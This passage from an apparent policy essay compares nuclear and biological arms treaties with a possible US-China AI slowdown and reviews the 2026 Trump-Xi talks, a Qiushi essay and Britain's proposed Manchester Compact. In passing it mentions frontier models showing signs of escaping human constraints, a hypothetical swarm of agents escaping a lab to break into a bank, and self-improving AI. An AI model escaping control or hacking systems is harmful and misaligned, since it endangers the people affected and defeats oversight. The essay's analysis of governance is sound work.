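Data centres, like missile silos, are big, expensive and slow to build. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, and only a few places can make them. These similarities are the best reason to think an agreement on AI could work.

A missile treaty had some advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A few hundred warheads were enough to destroy either country, so it hardly mattered if one side hid twenty more. But a small hidden lead in AI might grow, especially if the AI was improving itself. AI, unlike a missile, can also be copied onto a hard drive. Governments owned all the missiles, which had no civilian use, whereas private companies own most of the AI chips and use them to make money. A treaty that limited those chips would cost both economies money every day.

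Another difference is how much the technology would change during negotiations. The SALT I talks took about 30 months. The length of task that AI can finish has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow more than 300-fold in 30 months. By the time diplomats signed an agreement, the systems it covered would no longer matter much.

SALT I also shows the risk of limiting the wrong thing. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising for years. A limit on big training runs could have a similar result if companies then moved their chips to reinforcement learning and automated research.

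The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, may be a closer match. Germs are small, easy to copy and useful to medicine, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. AI falls between the two cases. Training a frontier model still takes equipment that is hard to hide, but a finished model, like a germ, is easy to copy. That is a reason to limit the building of new systems while it still depends on huge data centres.

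Even good treaties need maintenance. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. When Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written statements, which are almost identical.

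The American statement calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants his government to call all AI super intelligence. The talks therefore cover AI in general, not just AI that far exceeds the best humans.

An incident channel could be very useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the US government was behind the attack. A quick message explaining the accident, with technical details to help the bank shut the agents out, could prevent a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I. But a hotline would not slow AI development in either country. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that, during the same visit, both leaders had rebuffed the calls from American tech figures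 to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). At the talks, he had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He may see guardrails as looser than regulation, but he hasn't explained the difference.

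Bessent gave the only specific example. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the decision to start a bombing campaign. "Involved" is also vague. If one of the people Harari spoke to was right, an officer who spends 30 seconds approving a target is already involved.

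*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the arrangement. In the Chinese account, People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump in China's Shenzhen* (2026), Xi asks both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That account doesn't mention military decisions or the dialogue whose next session the two sides had promised for November.

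An unwritten understanding can still matter, because officials may act on a commitment they have heard their president make, but the other side has nothing to check. Bessent also said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

According to the same Chinese account, the two leaders also discussed Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support its independence. Taiwan was not part of the talks, although it would be essential to any agreement that relied on counting chips.

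### China's position

American opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China would never join one. That assumption is reasonable if Chinese leaders see no danger, because they would still be trying to get the 4 in the example.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay that suggests otherwise. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, after the talks,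 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently still stood by it.

The warning takes up very little of a long essay, and the author never calls for slowing down. Much of the rest is about fairness. The author complains that a few rich countries have 87% of the world's large models and 91% of the venture capital, and wants poorer countries to get computing power and training. The author also asks every country to respect the others' right to choose how they govern AI, which would make intrusive inspections difficult.

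青原 recommends that rivals start by cooperating on subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust through projects that work. This is sensible if the rivals have decades, but 青原 also complains that international negotiations take years while AI changes by the day. Sharing a flood warning system would also be little evidence of whether either side would stop a training run.

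The author blames the lack of trust partly on repeated rounds of American export controls, and says they have held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The Commerce Department announced its latest restrictions on the day *Qiushi* published the essay. The controls are Washington's only policy that deliberately slows the development of frontier AI, but they slow it only in China, which gives China less reason to slow down voluntarily.

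China seems to be planning seriously for loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. Chinese companies sound less worried. Jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, the people building the models in China may see much less danger than the *Qiushi* essay describes. The same gap exists in the United States between Trump and some of Anthropic's researchers.

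### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

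None of the four guardrails limits how fast anyone develops AI, but the one about stepping in could slow development if governments took it literally. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If nobody can show that people could control the next generation of AI, a government that insisted on control would have to stop companies from building it. Companies can agree to the guardrail and keep building if it is only an aspiration.

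The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December. The details should make it clearer which reading Burnham intends. A standard that required developers to pass a test before training a larger model would slow down any that failed.

The G20 works by consensus, so both Trump and Xi must agree to the compact. Xi could accept most of it, since he already says that AI must stay under human control. Trump is harder to persuade because he has warned about regulation, and Britain has little to threaten him with.

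Burnham has also put an international agreement ahead of a British AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. He may fear that companies would leave a country that acted first, which is the two-player problem on a smaller scale. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British law that let inspectors into its laboratories would give other governments something to copy. Britain could pass that law without waiting for Miami or Manchester.

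### What would count as slowing down

A real slowdown would affect what companies build, not only what they sell. One sign would be a leading company publicly choosing not to start a larger training run that it had the chips and money for, or keeping its best new model from its own researchers for months. Outsiders would have to be able to confirm it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 could serve as a baseline. If a later assessment found that the company's internal models were improving half as fast, even though its spending on chips had kept growing, Harari could no longer say that nobody was slowing down.

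That would still be only one company, and for the race to slow, at least the leading American and Chinese developers would have to accept a limit at the same time. The limit would have to be numerical, such as a maximum size for training runs or a minimum wait before a new model may help build its successor. It would also have to cover models that are never sold. Each side would need a way to detect cheating by the other within weeks, before the cheater could gain an advantage. An agreement that only kept humans "involved" would meet none of these conditions, even if it were welcome for other reasons.

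An electricity shortage, or a war that closed Taiwan's chip factories, could also slow progress without anyone choosing it. Safety researchers would get some extra time, but the rivals would trust each other no more than before, and they would start racing again as soon as they had the chips.
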